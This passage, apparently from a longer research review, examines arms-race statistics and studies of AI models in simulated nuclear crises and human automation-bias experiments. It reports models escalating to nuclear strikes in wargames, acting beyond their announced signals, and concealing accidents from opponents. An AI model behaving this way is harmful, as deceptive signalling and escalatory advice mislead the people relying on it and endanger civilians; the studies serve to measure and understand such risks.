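Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that a correlation was not enough. They wanted researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

A crisis between Greece and the Ottoman Empire illustrates how an arms race can directly raise the risk of war. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, the Greek prime minister and a senior staff officer seriously considered attacking before the Ottoman ships arrived. The ships' expected arrival had created the kind of motive for preventive war that Fearon's model describes. The First World War then broke out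 and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet, which removed the reason to attack. Spending figures might show that both countries were buying ships, but not that Greece considered attacking.

Arms races might instead prevent wars through deterrence, and a study that examines only disputes cannot detect this. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 do not. The pairs that arm are so afraid of each other's weapons that they have only 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars. The others have 50 disputes, of which 5 become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find that 30% became wars after arming and 10% without it, and would conclude that arming is dangerous, even though the pairs that armed fought fewer wars.

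Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, although they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred conflict. This is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that arms races keep the peace, though deterrence may still have worked in particular cases.

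The remaining possibility is that hostility causes both the arming and the war, which could produce Sample's result even if weapons had no effect. Suppose bitter rivals have 100 disputes, of which 30% become wars, and milder opponents have 200, of which 5% do, and that arming does not change these rates. Bitter rivals arm before 80 of their disputes and milder opponents before 20 of theirs.

- After a build-up, there are 24 wars between bitter rivals and 1 between milder opponents, or 25 in 100 disputes (25%).
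- Without a build-up, there are 6 wars between bitter rivals and 9 between milder opponents, or 15 in 200 disputes (7.5%).

The real figures were 26% and 8%. A researcher could detect the shared cause by comparing bitter rivals only with other bitter rivals, since their rate is 30% with or without arms. Gibler and colleagues similarly studied only rivals and still found a link. They also estimated separately the chance that a dispute begins and the chance that it becomes a war. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and the same two rivals may arm in the years when they are most hostile to each other. Governments may also arm because they expect a war.

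In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined arms races at different stages of a rivalry and found a link to war only in the late stages. This fits better with the idea that a build-up adds to hostility created by years of disputes than with the idea that weapons cause war on their own, since weapons alone should also cause war early in a rivalry. Relations between Greece and Turkey from 1930 to 1956 also support this interpretation. Nioutsikos and colleagues found that both countries built up their forces at times during this period, mainly in response to the Second World War and the early Cold War, but had no militarised disputes with each other.

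Rivalry may not fully explain the link between arms build-ups and escalation, however. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that, in Sample's work on the period before 1946, build-ups were associated with escalation independently of rivalry. The evidence from that period is most consistent with arming having a real effect, but a smaller one than the raw counts suggest.

Wallace argued that arms races were at the very least an early warning of escalation, which could be true whether or not they cause wars. But if hostility produces both the weapons and the wars, a treaty that limits weapons would remove the warning without reducing the danger of war, and settling the underlying dispute would do more good.

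### After 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the research to minor states. Mutual build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. Among major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the pattern's disappearance after 1945, since leaders have more reason to stop short of war when it could destroy their own cities. But alliances and trade also changed after 1945, and the counts cannot separate these influences. The disappearance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because major powers have fought so few wars since then. If nuclear rivals went through 20 disputes after build-ups, and each dispute had a 5% chance of becoming a major war, they would still avoid one in all 20 disputes about 36% of the time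 (0.95^20). A 5% risk per dispute would be very serious if the war could kill millions.

Some recent evidence is more favourable to deterrence. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years, counting any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. A 12% rise in a country's military spending, about the average yearly change, did not make conflict more likely in the next few years. In the long run, it was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of conflict, from an average of 26%. They argue that the true reduction may be larger, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

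The fall came entirely from conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups, and spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of countries and again found no significant effect on direct fighting. They found an effect only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. By that broader measure, an 11% rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with a relative reduction of about 5% in the chance of conflict ten years later.

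These results contradict the earlier research less than they might seem to, because combined spending is a poor measure of an arms race. If two countries have equal budgets, the total grows by 11% when both raise their spending by 11%, which is a mutual build-up, but also when only one of them raises its spending, by 22%.

Benmelech and Monteiro also found that higher spending made wars deadlier. When all the participants in a conflict spent 12% more, annual battle deaths rose by 1.8%, or about 22 people in a typical conflict. This finding is relevant to how large a war grows once it has started, but most of the conflicts in their data were far smaller than a war between major powers.

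### Applying the record to AI

The biggest obstacle to applying these studies to AI is that they mostly measure military spending, and sometimes the number of personnel. Researchers use these figures because countries have recorded them for two centuries. A software update that lets thousands of existing drones find targets without an operator might barely change either figure. A count of soldiers would also not reflect the growth in Maven's users.

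In the 1950s the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races to have more weapons from races to have better ones. Competition over AI is mainly about having better ones, and Nioutsikos and colleagues note that researchers have done too little to connect the two kinds of race. They use spending per soldier as an imperfect measure of quality. This measure could mislead when drones replace soldiers, because an army that halved its personnel and kept its budget would seem to have doubled its quality.

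Spending data also cannot show why a state is arming. Nioutsikos and colleagues call a mutual build-up an arms race only if each side is arming to compete with the other, and scholars dispute whether the competition over AI meets that standard. Results can also depend on how a build-up is measured. Greece and the Ottoman Empire had 14 militarised disputes between 1866 and 1924. If only above-average growth in spending counts as a build-up, there was one build-up in that period, and only two disputes came during it or soon after. If any sustained growth counts, between 40% and 57% of the disputes began during build-ups.

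Richardson thought the dangerous races were those in which the rate of arming kept increasing. Later researchers mostly measured how fast spending grew, not whether that growth was speeding up. If Richardson was right, their averages could understate the danger of a technology that improves faster every year. The studies also cover few pairs of nuclear rivals and no weapons that could react to each other before a person intervened.

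The gap between 8% and 26% therefore does not show that AI competition triples the risk of a large war. That conclusion assumes that the whole gap is causal, that AI has the same effect as battleships and infantry, and that a pattern that disappeared among major powers after 1945 has returned.

The findings about context are more useful because they depend less on the type of weapon. Sample found that, in almost all circumstances, disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes. Together with the evidence on rivalry, this suggests that AI weapons are most worrying between states that have a long history of confrontation and claim the same land, as India and Pakistan do, and much less worrying between friendly states that adopt the same systems at the same speed.

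Researchers could study AI more directly by recording when rivals field particular systems, whether or not a dispute follows, as Gibler and colleagues did for earlier arms races. They could then check government records for evidence that one side was responding to the other. But answers would come slowly. Sample's comparison used 257 disputes, only 31 of which became wars, and military AI may change many times before rivals that field it have had that many disputes.

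## Crisis simulations played by AI models

To see how AI might advise a government in a crisis, researchers describe an invented crisis to a language model (a program that learns to write from large amounts of text) and ask what the government should do. National-security agencies have begun to use such models for analysis and planning, so the answers matter even if no government lets software decide to go to war.

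### Two early studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight imaginary countries, all played by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

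Each action had a severity score, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. No model's average score fell significantly over the 14 days, and every model built up its countries' armed forces even when the world started calm. GPT-3.5's average score in the calm world rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They made up 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions, and it once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason. In the calm world, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one.

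A game played only by AI models cannot show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to three versions of GPT. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, in which an American AI weapon later misfired and caused casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

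The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick out targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when it was told the president's priorities, which included avoiding an escalating crisis. The models were also poor at simulating particular kinds of people, as their choices did not change significantly when the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

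### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises between two rival nuclear powers, each led by an AI model. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all leading models at the time. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

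On each turn, a model went through the same steps:

- It assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgment.
- It predicted the opponent's next move.
- It announced what it intended to do. Payne calls this the signal.
- It chose what it would actually do, which could differ from the signal.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's move. The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see.

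| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional attacks, up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a demonstration explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
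| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy major cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war: an attack on the capital and population centres |

The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an option worth 125 or more, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the affected side was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did, and the opponents interpreted them as deliberate aggression.

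Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude reliably followed its signals when little was at stake, but when it chose an action between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. The record of recent turns showed its opponents this pattern, but they didn't adapt.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (about 7% of decisions). Payne counts this as reduced aggression rather than accommodation, though a side that had gained ground would give something up by going back.

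### What the 95% figure counts

The number most often quoted from the tournament is 95%, but sources use it to measure different things. Payne wrote in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) uses 95% both for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and for games with tactical (battlefield) nuclear use.

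The confusion begins with Payne's paper, which uses the 95% figure for two different results, each of which occurred in 20 of the 21 games. The first is that both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling (125 or above), which at least one side did in all 21 games. The second is that at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use. The one game that stayed below 450 must be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

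The label "tactical use" is slightly too broad, because the range from 450 upwards includes the two threats at 850 and 950. The 95% is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which someone struck the enemy with a nuclear weapon, and it does not measure how many games ended in an attack on cities.

Strategic nuclear war occurred only three times, and a model chose it only once, when Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to strategic nuclear war, by one step from a final warning (950) and by three steps from a campaign of battlefield strikes (725). GPT-5.2 had described that campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, which probably added to the confusion, but says explicitly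 in the main account that it did not.

Opponents de-escalated in 25% of their responses to 268 actions at 125 or above, many of which were only alerts or threats. Axios incorrectly reported this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% in another.

The same behaviour also sounds more alarming when counted per game than per decision. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would include at least one that did. The models' decisions were not independent, since each side responded to the other, but the calculation shows that a fairly uncommon choice can appear in nearly every game.

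### Deadlines and the scoring rule

In nine games the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table leaves out games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
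| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached 450 in one of the six games Payne counts for it without a deadline, and in all eight with one. A losing side has some reason to wait if it may recover later, but on the last turn it has nothing left to protect. On the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

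However, Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. The open-ended games concerned the loyalty of allies and the rise of a new power. The games with deadlines included the overthrow of the player's government and an expected nuclear attack, in which the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the scenario.

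The scoring also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a lead of five points won the game outright. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy cities (850), the other copy chose a lesser nuclear threat (350), and the first copy won at once. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count towards the result, whereas a real leader who won this way might lose all their own cities.

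The rule also means that models lost games by showing restraint, as GPT-5.2 did when there was no deadline. If a defence ministry compared models by how often they won a simulation like this, it would tend to select those that escalated more. Competition could then influence which models armed forces adopt, even if nobody wanted an aggressive adviser.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models for a single decision at a time, with no opponent. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514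 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options every time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

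Models that were cautious about escalation were not always cautious about other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always answered no when asked whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons.

A larger problem for anyone seeking advice is that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, so an officer who received one would often have received a non-nuclear answer by asking again. Consistent models are not necessarily safe, however. Gemini gave consistent answers most often, on 72% of prompts, but also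 recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country the model advised. In otherwise identical situations, the average across models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for only three of them, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

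Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, so nobody knows whether human experts would threaten nuclear force in 5% of them or 30%. The benchmark therefore shows how the models differ from one another, but not whether they are more aggressive than experts would be.

### Changing the language or the instructions

Even the language a model reasons in can change its answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on the last move of a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or already far ahead, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

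When the country was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When the country was losing and could win only by launching, Sonnet launched in 97% of English runs and 90% of Japanese ones, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90% in English to 43% in Japanese.

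To find out why, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in and varied this separately from the language of the prompt. These are the launch rates when the country was far ahead:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. The instruction also had a large effect, since an English prompt without it led to launches in only 40% of runs. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is full of words for survivors and the things the bombs damaged, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on those associations. The Japanese answers often mentioned lost lives and moral duty, although the prompt did not.

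This does not work for every model. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Using French raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53% to 100% when the country was already winning. A Claude model translated the prompts, which might have introduced small differences in wording. Those differences could not explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both figures come from the same English prompt.

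Plain instructions can also help. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed the calm-world version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They either changed its temperature, which controls how random its output is, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
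| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write down how to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear strikes disappeared with the instruction about de-escalation, but they had already been rare, averaging 0.08 per country in each game, or about six across eight countries and ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of these models are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, that a user who wants less escalation can get it from this model by asking. The game did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A government under pressure from a rival might also write instructions that encourage escalation.

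### Why the models escalate

Researchers disagree about whether the cause lies in the models, in the text they learned from or in the games. Payne emphasises the models, because different ones behaved very differently in the same situation. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without passing 125. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more common. On this view, the training raises the pressure needed to make a model escalate but does not rule escalation out. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base in 2024 fits the idea, since it lacked such training and ordered far more nuclear strikes. (Panda and Reddie describe Payne's hypothesis as one about how this training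 produces escalation, which is nearly the reverse.)

"It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," said Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, as The Decoder reported. Panda and Reddie blame the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public documents learns only from the confident statements. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but did not test it.

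The effect of Japanese is some evidence that training text matters. But training text alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 held back in one game and used nuclear weapons in another, since its training text was the same in both.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war. When they then gave that country an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms,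 the players began using nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, so these results are preliminary.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the larger studies, which makes it possible to compare one model across different designs.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, no opponent to beat | Nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
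| Payne | Game with a deadline | 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Last move, told to win, no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

These figures count different things, and a long game gives a model many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. But the results of the single questions in the first and last rows differ too much for a fixed disposition to explain. The contrast also suggests that a menu of options isn't enough to cause escalation, because Jensen and colleagues used a menu too. In the high-use games, the model could win a contest by going nuclear, with little or no penalty in the game. The choice of model still matters within a given design. In Touchent's English runs with the sides level, GPT-5.2 always launched and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

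The explanations are therefore compatible. A game can create a reason to escalate, while the text a model learned from and how it was trained affect how strongly it responds. Escalation would still be a concern if explicit goals turned out to be the main cause, because governments also have goals and deadlines, and an officer who consults a model in a crisis will probably tell the model about them.

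League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying whether the game sets the player's goal and whether the player picks actions from a menu. If the model escalated only when the game set its goal, earlier studies would mostly have measured the effects of their own rules. If it escalated in every version, the cause would more likely lie in the model. Separating the effects of training text from those of later training would take a harder experiment, with models that were identical except for the text they were first trained on.

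Running the same model more times would not remove a bias that every run shares. For example, League and Dawson found that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning. In their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game.

### From simulated crises to real ones

These studies bear mostly on the last of the three links between AI competition and large-scale war, whether a conflict grows once it has begun, because nearly all of them start in the middle of a crisis. The 2024 games that started in a calm world also bear on whether a conflict begins, since the models armed and sometimes attacked without provocation. None of the studies examined whether rivalry leads states to field such models before testing them properly.

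A model's recommendation is only one step toward war, so the percentages are not probabilities of war. Suppose that a country faces one nuclear crisis in a decade, that its leaders have a 50% chance of consulting a model and that the model recommends nuclear use 2% of the time. If leaders follow such a recommendation one time in 100, the chance that the advice leads to a nuclear strike in that decade is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If they follow it half the time, the chance is 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. The simulations estimate only how often a model recommends nuclear use. Estimating how people respond to a machine's advice requires experiments with people. Even the final figure would not measure the risk that AI adds, because some of those leaders would have ordered a strike without the advice, and advice from a cautious model might have dissuaded others.

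Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Leo Keay, whose article for RUSI proposed using models to explore paths of escalation, likewise thinks abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real crises. Keay instead supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and has it work through specific contingencies, such as a US-China conflict over Taiwan in 2030. This may make the simulated crises more realistic, but it does not show how often real ones will occur.

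Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their scenarios to human experts, and that comparison would make the existing results much more informative. If the experts threatened nuclear force as often as GLM did, and their answers varied as much as the models' answers did between runs, the benchmark would mostly show that these are hard questions. If the experts almost never threatened nuclear force, there would be a stronger case for keeping such models away from the officials who prepare a leader's options.

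## Experiments with officers, officials and the public

Researchers study how people respond to AI in a crisis by giving them an imaginary crisis or task and randomly varying one detail between groups. If the groups' responses differ by more than chance would explain, that detail is probably the reason. Researchers have varied what participants know about a rival's AI, whether a computer controls a nuclear threat, and whether advice comes from an algorithm or a person.

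### Knowledge of a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose small ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. One randomly chosen group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's scripted moves, which became more violent each round.

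In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four Green advisers. In the last round, it launched large-scale attacks on both countries and hit Green's early-warning radars. After each attack, the players chose a military response and rated the risk that it would lead to nuclear war.

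The two groups did not differ significantly in the kind or forcefulness of their first responses, in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or in how they rated the nuclear risk. But in the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that a harder blow would make up for the gap in their intelligence.

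CSIS presents the first-round result as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The games cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival that had AI and differed in what they knew about it. CSIS suggests that future games include a rival without AI.

A sample of 29 is also too small to rule out even a large effect. If ignorance of the rival's AI doubled the share of players who choose a forceful response, from 30% to 60%, a standard test with 14 players in one group and 15 in the other would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 50 players in each group. The players discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in their group.

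The last-round difference could also be a false positive, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of AI had no effect on anything, and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. A larger study should test this result first, because it concerns how far a war grows once it has begun. If that study confirms it, states that hide their military AI may provoke heavier attacks than states that reveal some of it.

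### Automated nuclear threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer controls it. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war, but a computer will not unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands over control is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, so that the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

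In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO attack. The AI system would protect territory Russia had seized, unlike the Soviet system Perimeter, which was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

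Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of Members of Parliament (MPs). The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under human control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
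| Estimated chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental nuclear attack | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under human control. Automation therefore made the threat more effective, but between 42% and 47% of people, depending on the version, still supported defying it.

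The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it. Backing down might also be easier to explain to voters when the threat is unprecedented. The design could have contributed too, because each MP read both versions, while members of the public read only one, and this may have led some MPs to look for a difference. The sample was also small, and the reported level of significance implies that the true effect on MPs could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

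A threat that makes an opponent more likely to back down can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose NATO has a 50% chance of defying Putin's threat and a 41% chance of defying the computer's, a drop like the one among MPs. If Putin would carry out his threat 10% of the time when defied, the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.50 × 0.10, or 5%. Automation reduces that chance only if the computer would launch less than about 12% of the time (0.05 / 0.41). But the system is designed to make a launch close to certain. If it launched 90% of the time, the chance of a nuclear attack would be 0.41 × 0.90, or 37%, not counting accidents.

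A government might accept this danger if it was confident its opponent would give way. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that the results could tempt states to automate, though they consider the incentive somewhat limited because the MPs did not find the automated threat more credible. They had also expected automation to provoke the public into supporting higher military spending, a disadvantage for Russia, but found no significant effect.

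The scenario made the threat unusually easy to believe by having British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia had switched the system on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to wonder whether the system existed and whether Putin had secretly kept a way to stop it.

### Identifying aircraft with an algorithm's help

Most of the other experiments concern automation bias (trusting a machine's advice too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or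 a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know more are aware of its limits. However, these rates combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Few people had expert knowledge, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

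In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin examined good and bad advice separately. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to check the advice.

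Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates include the rounds with correct advice, which were about half the total. Kahn and colleagues found rates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public when they looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

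Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that the study cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. Since there were only two possible answers, the public did little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public survey dates from 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and it covered nine countries rather than one academy.

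The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and interprets this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes about 1,560 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it seems to cover all those with advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who gave the right answer, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because a participant could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a right answer.

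### Deciding whether to strike

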